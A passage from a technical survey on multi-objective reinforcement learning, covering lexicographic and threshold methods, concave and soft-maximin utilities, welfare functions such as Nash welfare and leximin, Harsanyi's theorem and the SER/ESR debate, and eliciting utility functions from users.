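Skalse and colleagues also give a policy-gradient version, which adjusts the policy directly. It improves the top objective first, then the next one while penalising any decline in those above it. They tested both versions on safety tasks, with cost as the first objective and reward as the second. In a grid world with unsafe squares and random pushes, the value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. The pushes may explain this, since an agent that gives safety absolute priority cannot accept even a small risk on the way to the goal. The policy-gradient agents were about as safe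 as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

At a simulated road junction, no algorithm reduced collisions much below a random driver's, but the agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. That seems a poor description for a user whose first priority was avoiding collisions and who might prefer the car not to drive at all.

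The case for lexicographic methods is stronger when nobody knows what level of safety is possible, because the designer can aim for "as safe as possible" without choosing the number a constraint would need. Tercan and Prabhu point out that if the designer does have thresholds, a series of constrained problems can replace the lexicographic one. The designer checks whether some policy meets the most important threshold, then adds the next, and continues until no policy can meet them all.

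Thresholds also cause trouble for Q-learning. In a maze from Tercan and Prabhu, the agent must reach a goal and, as a lower priority, avoid bad tiles. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the threshold is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Only the final move into the goal has a value of 1. Earlier moves have values of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, all below the threshold, so the agent pursues the goal and ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every move that keeps the goal reachable has a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to arrive. Q-learning also fails when the thresholded objective gives rewards along the way. An agent that needs 10 and has already collected 6 should look for 4 more, but the standard algorithm still compares the agent's future return with 10.

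Tercan and Prabhu therefore adjust the policy directly. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and alters each step so that it should not reduce any objective of higher priority. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy with a 90% success rate when the priority was to avoid bad tiles, and four of ten did when the priority was to reach the goal. This is progress, since thresholded Q-learning fails completely on these problems, but the algorithm is still not reliable, even on such small mazes.

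Dornheim's *gTLO* (2022) keeps Q-learning but trains one neural network for many thresholds, so a user can change the threshold without retraining. Dornheim tested it on deep-sea treasure, a grid world where a submarine can fetch nearby treasure quickly or spend more steps reaching larger treasures further away. The Pareto front of deterministic policies has ten points and is not convex. A network trained on weighted sums found only the two extremes, while gTLO found 98% of the points on average. gTLO first found the whole front after about 61,000 steps, compared with 142,000 for a variant that trained a separate network for each threshold.

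Dornheim also cites an older result on this task, in which Chebyshev Q-learning scored 938 out of a possible 1,155. The score measures the area that the discovered outcomes dominate. The Chebyshev formula can select every point on the front, so the shortfall must come from the learning. But gTLO is limited to tasks that end and in which the thresholded reward arrives at the last step. Dornheim tested it with two objectives.

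Later work has mostly extended these methods. *LPPG-RL* (2025) also uses projected policy gradients, and argues that finding a lexicographic optimum by filtering a Pareto front becomes impractical with many objectives, because it requires a dense and accurate front. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans one objective at a time with a small slack, and allows the top objective to be the worst single cost on the route instead of the total. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies lexicographic order to norms, so that minimizing expected violations takes priority over reward.

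*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to generate scientific ideas and scores them on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items met. The paper calls this reward lexicographic, but it can favour an idea that fails on the priorities. With one point per item, an idea that meets everything gets 5, while an idea that misses two primary items but meets all the secondary ones gets 7. Five points per primary item and one per secondary item would give the intended order, because the four secondary items together are worth less than one primary item. A weighted sum works here only because the checklist has finitely many possible scores.

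### Diminishing returns

A more cautious alternative is to apply a concave transform f to each objective and add the results:

u(v) = f(v₁) + f(v₂)

Each further unit of an objective then adds less utility than the one before, so an agent gains most by improving whatever it is short of. With the square root as f, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 3.16, while (4, 4) scores 4. Utility does not jump at a threshold, and no objective has absolute priority.

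Vamplew and colleagues argue on safety grounds for limiting how hard an agent pursues any one reward. If the reward does not fully capture what people want, an agent that maximises it without limit may cause harm, for example by gathering more of a shared resource than it needs. A utility that flattens as returns rise shifts the agent's effort to other objectives. This does not work with a single objective, they note, because the agent still gains from every extra unit, so they suggest a utility that falls once the agent has collected enough.

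*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from loss aversion and from conflicts among values, both between people and within one person. Soft maximin gives most weight to the worst objective without ignoring the rest. Smith and colleagues later tested a transform called SFELLA in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2023). They found that it avoided some problems of thresholds and responded more to rewards than MORE, an earlier loss-averse method. When they added an inexhaustible resource to a foraging task, SFELLA collected more of it while giving up very little of the original resource.

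The smooth Chebyshev formula is also a form of soft maximin when all objectives have the same weight and target. Other versions need checking, because some penalise the agent for improving an objective. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a soft maximum as a weighted average of the objectives, with weights exp(αvᵢ). Reversing the sign of α gives a soft minimum, but with weights exp(−vᵢ) it scores (4, 5) at 4.27 and (4, 100) at only 4.00.

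One objection to concave transforms is that their curvature is arbitrary. If f raises each objective to a power, the compromise scores higher than the extremes for exponents below about 0.76 and lower for exponents above it. Exponents of 0.5 and 0.8 both express diminishing returns, so wanting diminishing returns is not enough to choose between them.

Loss-averse transforms can be even more sensitive to the choice of units. One example is f(x) = log(1 + x) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses. With this transform, a loss of 3 on one objective cancels a gain of about 190 million on the other, which is close to giving absolute priority to avoiding losses. If the designer measures both objectives in units ten times as large, the same loss cancels a gain of only about 4.2 in the original units, which is a mild preference.

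Adding the transformed objectives also ignores which values occur together. Under ESR, a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores the same as one between (10, 10) and (0, 0), whatever f is. A user who needs some of both objectives in the same episode would prefer the second coin flip, which provides both half the time. This user needs a formula that combines the objectives before averaging over episodes.

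Weights and thresholds are arbitrary too, but users can argue about "30 minutes", while few people can argue about an exponent. A designer can make the curvature easier to discuss by turning it into a comparison. The square root, for instance, implies that the user is indifferent between (4, 4) and (16, 0), so it is the wrong transform if the user would clearly choose one of them.

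## Choosing a welfare function when the objectives belong to different people

Suppose a logistics company trains an agent to complete as many deliveries as possible. Total deliveries rise, but service to some places gets much worse. The engineers increase the reward for deliveries to those places, and the agent starts to neglect others. Fan, Peng and colleagues use this example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They argue for treating each customer as a separate objective and combining the objectives with a welfare function, a utility function whose inputs are the outcomes of different people or groups.

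The mathematics is the same as for any other utility function. But when the objectives belong to different people, a designer can use requirements of fairness as well as intuitions about curvature, because some of these requirements are easy to state and many people accept them. For example, swapping two people's outcomes should not change how good the result is.

### From the sum to the minimum

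An agent might have to choose between (9, 1) and (4, 4), where the first number is one person's outcome and the second is another's. The first option has the larger total, but the second gives both people the same outcome.

The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's outcomes. Maximin looks only at the person who is worst off. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order as their product. All three belong to the family of power means, or p-means, defined for positive outcomes v₁ to vₙ as

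Mₚ(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average, which gives the same ranking as the sum. It approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity.

| Welfare function | (9, 1) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Power mean with p = 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum (p towards minus infinity) | 1 | 4 |

Lowering p gives more influence to whoever has less. The options (9, 1) and (4, 4) tie at p = 1/2, so an agent would choose (9, 1) at p = 0.51 and (4, 4) at p = 0.49. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that small changes in p can lead to very different policies, and propose preparing a small portfolio of policies that covers every p up to 1.

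Some papers use a different parameter for the same rankings. *FairDICE* (2025) sums v^(1−α)/(1−α) over the people, or log v when α = 1, and calls this α-fairness. This sum ranks outcomes the same way as the power mean with p = 1 − α. For example, α = 2 gives the same ranking as the harmonic mean, which is 1.8 for (9, 1).

Like Chebyshev scalarisation, maximin creates ties, for example between (4, 4) and (4, 9). Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. It resembles a lexicographic order, and no utility function can represent either one, but leximin gives priority to whoever is worst off instead of to an objective fixed in advance.

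In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi objects that maximin discriminates against the legitimate needs of people who happen to be well off, healthy or talented. The objection applies equally to leximin, which ranks (4, 4) above (1,000,000, 3.99).

### Gini weights and Lorenz dominance

The generalised Gini function is a less extreme way to favour the worst off. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best and takes a weighted sum, with weights that never increase along the list. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, (9, 1) scores (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 9 = 3.67 and (4, 4) scores 4. The weights depend on rank, so the same person may get the larger weight under one policy and the smaller weight under another.

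Putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a regularised version that breaks maximin's ties by putting a weight of 1 on the worst outcome and a small weight ε on each of the others. In the ordinary Gini function, the weights fall by equal amounts from the worst outcome to the best. They are 3/4 and 1/4 for two people, and 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three (Mongin and Pivato, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, 2018). Of our two options, (4, 4) scores higher when the weight on the worse outcome is above 5/8.

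Gini weights are easier to explain to a committee than an exponent. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 mean that one unit for the worse-off person counts as much as two units for the better-off person. This trade-off stays the same however large the gap between them is. Under Nash welfare, a unit for the worse-off person counts for more as the ratio between their outcomes grows.

Lorenz dominance compares some options without any choice of weights. We sort each vector from worst to best and write down its running totals.

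| Outcome | Worst outcome | Total of both |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 8 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 10 |

One vector Lorenz-dominates another if, when each vector's values are added from smallest to largest, each of its running totals is at least as large and at least one is larger. So (5, 5) Lorenz-dominates (9, 1), although neither Pareto-dominates the other. A designer who accepts Lorenz dominance can therefore discard some policies on the Pareto front before choosing a welfare function. But (4, 4) and (9, 1) are incomparable, since (4, 4) has the larger minimum and (9, 1) has the larger total.

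The generalised Gini function is a weighted sum of these running totals. For two people with weights w₁ and w₂, the score is (w₁ − w₂) times the first total plus w₂ times the second. For (9, 1), this again gives 1/3 + 10/3 = 3.67. If the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, both coefficients are positive, so a vector that Lorenz-dominates another always scores higher.

### Axioms that separate the welfare functions

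Four requirements, or axioms, distinguish most of these functions.

- Anonymity: exchanging people's outcomes leaves welfare unchanged.
- Monotonicity: raising someone's outcome without lowering anyone else's increases welfare.
- The transfer principle, also called the Pigou-Dalton principle: moving an amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one increases welfare, provided that the amount is smaller than the gap between them.
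- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's outcomes by the same positive number in every option leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

| Welfare function | Anonymity | Monotonicity | Transfer principle | Scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nash welfare, positive outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other power means with finite p < 1, positive outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
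| Maximin | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generalised Gini, positive and strictly decreasing weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Maximin fails the transfer principle because it ignores a transfer between two people who are both better off than a third.

Only Nash welfare satisfies all four conditions, and the two-person case shows why. The options (9, 1) and (3, 3) have the same product. Dividing the first person's outcomes by 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (1, 3). Scale invariance means this doesn't change the ranking, and anonymity means the new options tie, so (9, 1) and (3, 3) tie as well. Monotonicity makes (4, 4) better than (3, 3), and therefore better than (9, 1). The same steps show that any two options with equal products tie.

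Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every welfare function satisfying four axioms ranks policies as Nash welfare does, for any number of people, in problems with at least four actions in each state. The axioms are anonymity, continuity, a Pareto axiom equivalent to monotonicity, and a condition that the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each person's values under them. The generalised Gini function fails the ratio condition for any choice of weights.

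But the ratio condition is scale invariance in another form, so most of the result follows from it. Someone who thinks the size of a gain matters, and not just the percentage, has no reason to accept this condition. The proof also needs positive values. Mandal and Gan allow rewards of zero, but a product that stays at zero when someone gains violates their Pareto axiom.

Mandal and Gan also show that the Nash-optimal policy gives each person at least 1/n of what that person would get under the maximin policy. This guarantee can still leave someone with much less than maximin would give them. Suppose two policies are worth (1, 1) and (100, 0), and the agent may mix them. Maximin selects (1, 1). Nash welfare, applied to average outcomes, is highest when the agent uses the second policy about 49.5% of the time, which gives averages of 50 and 0.505. Compared with maximin, the first person gains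 49 and the second loses almost half of an already small amount.

### Units and the zero point

If an engineer records the second person's outcomes in units a tenth of the size, (9, 1) and (4, 4) become (9, 10) and (4, 40). Nash welfare still favors the second option, because the products are now 90 and 160. Maximin switches from the second option to the first, because the minimums change from 1 and 4 to 9 and 4. The sum switches from the first option to the second, because the totals change from 10 and 8 to 19 and 44.

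Fan and colleagues value scale invariance because engineers no longer have to tune the relative sizes of different people's rewards. But it also prevents Nash welfare from reflecting real differences in size. If one person's gains are ten times as important as another's, multiplying them by 10 to account for this does not change the ranking.

Nash welfare also depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every outcome turns (9, 1) and (4, 4) into (19, 11) and (14, 14), with products of 209 and 196, so the unequal option now ranks higher. Any constant above 3.5 reverses the ranking in this way. The sum, maximin, leximin and the generalised Gini function all keep their rankings when everyone's outcomes shift by the same amount.

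In an ordinary MDP with fixed-length episodes, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But with Nash welfare, adding 0.1 to each person's reward at every step of an undiscounted 100-step episode raises each total by 10, which is enough to reverse the choice above.

When rewards are negative, the designer has to choose a zero point. Suppose two districts wait 1 and 9 minutes on average under one delivery policy, and 6 minutes each under another. As rewards these are (−1, −9) and (−6, −6), with products 9 and 36. Maximising the product would favour making both districts wait longer. The designer can instead measure minutes saved relative to a baseline. With a baseline of 10 minutes, the rewards are (9, 1) and (4, 4), with products 9 and 16, so Nash welfare selects the equal waits. With a baseline of 20, they are (19, 11) and (14, 14), with products 209 and 196,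 so it selects the unequal waits.

Nash welfare comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, where zero is what each person gets if negotiations fail. A comparable baseline here would be the waiting time before the company introduced the agent. This baseline is easier to defend than a number chosen to make all the rewards positive, but it still fails if a policy leaves some district worse off than before.

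No welfare function avoids comparisons between people. Mongin and Pivato credit the economist Amartya Sen with observing that a sum requires differences in utility to be comparable between people, while maximin requires levels of utility to be comparable. Nash welfare requires neither, but each person's utility must have a meaningful zero.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The main objection to all these nonlinear functions comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, and has three assumptions:

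- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so that the person ranks lotteries by the average of some utility U.
- Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If some people prefer one lottery and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

The third assumption is a Pareto condition. Together the assumptions imply that social welfare is a weighted sum

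W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b

with positive weights. The decisive axiom of expected utility is independence. If one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix each of them, in the same proportions, with any third option.

A coin flip shows why the assumptions rule out curvature. Suppose the numbers in (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) are utilities. Each person expects 5 from a fair coin flip between the first two options, so each is indifferent between the flip and a certain (5, 5). By the Pareto condition, society is indifferent too. Since society also follows expected utility, W(5, 5) must equal the average of W(10, 0) and W(0, 10). Under Nash welfare, W(5, 5) is 5 and the average is 0, so Nash welfare violates at least one assumption. Applying the same argument to other mixtures shows that W must be linear.

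The theorem does not fix the weights or require them to be equal. As Harsanyi acknowledges, preferences between uncertain prospects do not determine the zero or the scale of anyone's utility. Even choosing equal weights therefore requires someone to decide how one person's units compare with another's.

Another problem is that the utilities represent choices between lotteries, and nothing in the axioms makes them a measure of well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Suppose each person ranks lotteries over returns by the average square root. Under Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, the objective is then to maximise the average of √G₁ + √G₂, where G₁ and G₂ are the two people's returns in an episode. This is ESR with a concave function of returns, so the theorem does not require the objective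 to be linear in the rewards that an engineer records. It does rule out adding curvature beyond what comes from people's own attitudes to risk, even though concern for equality would normally be a reason to add some.

### What SER and ESR each give up

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond replied with a case in which a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people, A and B. It can give the good to A or flip a coin to decide who gets it. If the government treats the two people alike, it is indifferent between A getting the good and B getting it, and independence then requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to A and flipping the coin. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives B a "fair shake", and concluded that society should not follow independence.

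Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, support the use of lotteries by citing the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots. A lottery gives everyone a chance and leaves less room for favouritism.

A concave welfare function under SER gives Diamond's answer. Under Nash welfare, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are each worth 3, but a coin flip between them averages (5, 5) and is worth 5. Independence would require the coin flip to be worth 3 as well. SER therefore satisfies the Pareto condition and makes people's prospects fairer (ex ante fairness), but it violates independence.

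Harsanyi objected that if a coin flip makes the outcome fairer, the government should ignore each result and flip again, forever. Epstein and Segal show that something like this can happen. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. Society maximises the product of expected utilities. The best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

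Once person 1 has won the health, however, the planned split gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a government that recalculates after the flip will abandon the plan. Epstein and Segal keep counting what each person could have won if the coin had landed the other way. The welfare function after the flip becomes u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives 172 for the original plan and 156 for the revision. This answers Harsanyi's objection, but welfare now depends on events that never happened, which may be hard to explain to the person who lost the coin flip.

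ESR does not favor the coin flip in Diamond's example. Somebody always ends up with nothing, so expected Nash welfare is zero whether the good is given to A or allocated by coin flip. Because ESR averages welfare over episodes, it satisfies independence. With a concave welfare function, it therefore violates the Pareto condition and can reject a lottery that everyone prefers.

If the returns are utilities, each person prefers a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives an expected utility of 5, to a certain (4, 4). Yet the coin flip's expected Nash welfare is 0, compared with 4 for the certain outcome. The zeros make this case extreme, but the conflict also arises without them. Mongin and Pivato compare a coin flip between (9, 81) and (81, 9) with one between (25, 64) and (64, 25). Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, but the sum of square roots is 12 in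 the first and 13 in the second, however the coin lands.

This objection holds only if the returns are utilities. If they are numbers of deliveries, and people rank lotteries by the average square root of that number, the coin flip is worth 1.58 to each person and a guaranteed 4 deliveries is worth 2. Both people then prefer the guaranteed deliveries, in agreement with ESR.

Someone might also defend ESR by arguing that unanimity can be spurious, though this defence does not work when both people agree on the odds, as with a coin flip. Mongin and Pivato describe two people who favour the same gamble because each sees a 0.6 probability that it will benefit them and harm the other. Society may reasonably disregard an agreement that rests on such contradictory beliefs. For the coin flip, a supporter of ESR has to argue that leaving someone with nothing is bad enough to override what both people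 wanted beforehand. That seems plausible for an irreversible medical decision and much less so for the order of tomorrow's deliveries.

Researchers who train fair agents disagree about whether to maximize expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the welfare of expected returns, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare, although it is computationally harder, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. The first argument shows only that the two criteria differ, since both use a nonlinear welfare function.

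The choice also affects how an agent should act. In *Fair Prophets* (2026), an agent divides a limited budget among people whose values it learns one at a time, and it cannot reverse its decisions. If the agent only has to balance expected outcomes, imbalances in different sequences can offset each other. But when it has to balance outcomes in every sequence, it must also consider how much of its budget remains for people who arrive later.

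One compromise is a weighted average of the two scores. The coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a Nash welfare of 5 under SER and 0 under ESR, while (4, 4) scores 4 under both, so the coin flip wins only if SER gets more than 80% of the weight. Mongin and Pivato report a warning from the economist Marc Fleurbaey that such averages can have the faults of both criteria.

Fleurbaey recommends a particular form of ESR. For each outcome, we find the level of well-being e that would be just as good for society if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of e over outcomes. This can still violate the Pareto condition, but it respects unanimous preferences when everyone faces the same lottery or when there is no risk.

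Power means already have this form, because the power mean of (e, e) is e. The logarithm of a power mean and the product of the returns do not, and under ESR that can change which option is chosen. Suppose a coin flip gives both people 1 or both people 9, while the alternative gives both 4 for certain. The two people always receive the same amount, so equality is not at stake, and both prefer the coin flip because its expected return is 5. Averaging the geometric mean also favors the coin flip, 5 to 4, but averaging its logarithm favors the alternative, 1.39 to 1.10. When returns are utilities, the geometric mean is therefore the safer choice for Nash welfare under ESR.

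## Eliciting the utility function from people

After choosing a form for the utility function u, the designer still has to set its parameters, such as the exponent of a power mean, the level of a threshold, or the shape of a concave curve. Only the user can supply these values, but most users have never thought about their preferences in such terms. The designer therefore asks them questions and infers u from the answers. This is called preference elicitation.

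### Why nonlinear preferences are harder to elicit

A weighted sum of d objectives has only d − 1 free parameters, since the weights sum to 1. A general nonlinear function can't be described with so few numbers. Deschamps and colleagues approximate one by dividing the range of each objective into r intervals, which splits the space of outcomes into r^d cells. They then record the average utility in each cell. With ten intervals per objective, each additional objective multiplies the number of cells by ten.

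| Objectives | Free weights in a weighted sum | Cells for a general utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 100,000 |
| 11 | 10 | 100 billion |

A realistic problem can have eleven objectives, as did the Amsterdam traffic problem that Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) worked on in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. People lose patience long before they have answered enough questions to fully specify a utility function u over that many objectives. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), participants who did not finish the questions left after an average of 8.3. The designer therefore has to assume a good deal about the form of u before asking anything.

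The answers are also noisy. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that people find it unnatural to put a number on how much they like something, and that these numbers vary with mood and even the weather. Comparisons between two options are easier and more stable over time, so most procedures rely on them. But comparisons depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most people chose a sure outcome over a gamble when the options were described in lives saved, but chose the gamble when the same options were described in deaths. Similarly, an engineer may infer a different utility curve if delivery policies are described by "minutes late" rather than "minutes saved".

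Users rarely know what is attainable. Someone might insist on scoring 9 on both objectives when the best balanced policy scores 5 on each. Zintgraf and colleagues show users only attainable options, because unattainable ones could bias users, raise false hopes and waste questions. But the answers then give little information about the utility function u beyond those options, which matters if a later policy reaches outcomes that nobody asked about.

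Asking people about the objectives in a reward vector can't reveal a preference about something the vector leaves out. For example, if a car's objectives are speed and comfort, questions about them won't show that the passenger hates motorways. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) makes the same point about user interfaces, and tests its method both on preferences restricted to the defined objectives and on free personalisation.

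### Matching the questions to the criterion

Under SER, the agent maximises u(V), where V is the average outcome. Replacing u with any increasing transform of it, such as its logarithm, leaves the best policy unchanged. SER therefore needs only ordinal information, meaning a ranking of average outcomes.

ESR needs cardinal information because the curvature of u affects how the agent treats risk. The three utilities below rank guaranteed outcomes identically but differ on the earlier coin flip between (1, 1) and (9, 9).

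| Utility function | Utilities of (1, 1) and (9, 9) | Certain outcome as good as the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean with p = 1/2 | 1 and 9 | (5, 5) |
| Its square root | 1 and 3 | (4, 4) |
| Its logarithm | 0 and 2.20 | (3, 3) |

To tell these three users apart, the designer has to ask about lotteries, because all three rank certain outcomes the same way. The standard method assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The user then names the probability q at which getting some outcome x for certain is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The utility of x is q. These answers determine u up to the choice of zero and unit, which doesn't affect the best policy under ESR.

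*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for language-model preference data. Two people can agree that one policy gives the better answer to one prompt and another policy gives the better answer to a second, but disagree about which policy is better overall because they differ on which improvement matters more. Their comparisons of the answers are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those comparisons picks the wrong policy for one of them. With enough data on how much each person would pay for a better answer, an algorithm can identify the policy that person prefers. Pooling this data across people is difficult, though, because a rich person may pay more for the same improvement.

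A coin flip can also show which criterion the user has in mind. Suppose u is the power mean with p = 1/2, and the designer offers a choice between a certain (4.5, 4.5) and a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Under SER, the flip is as good as a certain (5, 5), which is its average, so a user who thinks in averages takes the flip. Under ESR, the flip is only as good as a certain (4, 4), because each of its outcomes has utility 4, so a user who cares about each episode takes the certain outcome. The question tests the criterion without testing curvature, because the flip's two outcomes are equally good and the choices would be the same if u were the square root or logarithm of the power mean.

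Someone who hears "a coin flip" will probably imagine a single run, so for a policy that runs daily, it is better to say that half the days will give (9, 1) and the other half (1, 9). Under RSR, which adds up the utility of each step, the questions should be about sequences, such as whether (9, 1) followed by (1, 9) is better than (4.5, 4.5) twice.

Vamplew and colleagues add that the discount factor γ is part of the user's preference, although designers usually choose it without asking. Designers can estimate it with one question. If a user is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and 12 five steps later, γ is about 0.964.

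Designers also have to decide how to present a policy to the user. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, explain that comparing single runs is not enough. If one policy produces good and bad runs at random and another always produces mediocre ones, knowing how the user ranks the three kinds of run does not settle which policy is better. They instead summarise each policy by at most d + 1 of its possible runs, weighted so that their values average to the policy's value vector. For example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes with probability 0.9 and three hours with probability 0.1, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but a traveller with a plane to catch might well take the subway.

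These summaries preserve only the average, so they can mislead an ESR user. Suppose a policy returns (10, 0) a quarter of the time, (0, 10) a quarter of the time and (5, 5) half the time. A single run of (5, 5) and an equal mixture of the two extremes are both valid summaries. If the user's utility is the product of the objectives, these summaries score 25 and 0, while the policy's true score is 12.5. Showing a random sample of runs avoids this distortion but, as Shao and colleagues note, misses rare events. If a car crashes once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 20 runs has about a 0.2% chance of including a crash. The designer should state the probabilities of rare events separately.

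### Checking the form before fitting it

The classical procedure comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). It begins by testing whether the objectives are independent enough for a simple formula. An objective is utility independent of the others if the user's attitude to gambles on it stays the same whatever the levels of the others. When this holds in both directions for two objectives, the utility function has the form

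u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x)u₂(y)

where u₁ and u₂ each run from 0 to 1. The designer can now ask about one objective at a time to find u₁ and u₂, and needs just two more answers for k₁ and k₂.

Suppose both objectives run from 0 to 10. The constant k₁ is the probability q at which the user is indifferent between getting (10, 0) for certain and a gamble that gives (10, 10) with probability q and (0, 0) otherwise. If the user answers 0.3 for each objective, the last term has a coefficient of 0.4, so the user places extra value on doing well on both objectives at once. If u₁ and u₂ are linear, (4, 4) scores 0.304 and each extreme scores 0.3, so this user narrowly prefers the compromise from the three-action example.

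The designer can check whether the user's utility function needs the last term by using the two coin flips from earlier, which have the same expected utility under every additive utility function. For the user above, the flip between (10, 10) and (0, 0) has an expected utility of 0.5, and the flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an expected utility of 0.3.

With five objectives, ten levels of each and a multiplicative version of the formula, the designer needs about 45 numbers (eight intermediate levels and one constant per objective) instead of 100,000. But the independence condition rules out some common preferences. Suppose a passenger's utility is the smaller of speed and comfort. With comfort at 10, an even gamble between speeds of 0 and 10 is worth a guaranteed speed of 5. With comfort at 2, speed above 2 adds no utility, so the same gamble is worth a guaranteed speed of 1. The passenger's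 preferences violate the condition, and the designer should use a formula based on the minimum or on thresholds instead.

### Fitting a single parameter

If a designer has already chosen a power mean with equal weights for two people, one indifference judgment determines the exponent p. The designer asks what outcome that gives both people the same amount would be as good as (9, 1).

| Equal outcome judged as good as (9, 1) | Implied p |
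|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 1/2 |
| (3, 3) | 0 |
| (2, 2) | about −0.74 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | about −1.64 |

Few people could say with confidence whether (9, 1) is as good as (4, 4) or (3, 3), yet the first answer gives p = 1/2 and the second gives p = 0, which is Nash welfare. A question about a more unequal outcome separates these values of p better. (100, 1) is as good as (30.25, 30.25) at p = 1/2 and as good as (10, 10) at p = 0, so the two answers differ by a factor of about three instead of 4/3. But outcomes this unequal may be unattainable, and people may have no settled view of them.

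The calculation also assumes equal weights. A weighted sum with weights 3/8 and 5/8 also makes (9, 1) as good as (4, 4). A question that swaps the two people can distinguish the two functions, because (1, 9) is worth 4 under the power mean and 6 under the weighted sum. Each additional free parameter needs at least one more question like this.

When the utility function has several parameters, it helps to let an algorithm choose the questions. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) learns the weights of a Chebyshev utility from choices between pairs. It selects each pair by its knowledge gradient, the expected improvement in the final recommendation's utility after the user answers. By this measure, a question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same recommendation, even if the answer would reveal a lot about u. This suits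 a designer who needs one good policy rather than a detailed model of the user's preferences.

Besides making comparisons, users can supply these parameters by stating bounds on the objectives directly, as in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025). People recruited for the study took a five-question quiz to check that they understood the types of feedback, which suggests that even bounds need some explanation.

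### Learning a flexible function from comparisons

A designer who does not trust any formula for the utility function can use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It gives an estimate of each outcome's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate, and Bayes' rule updates both after every answer. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) warns that a Gaussian process may need more observations than a formula because it is more flexible.

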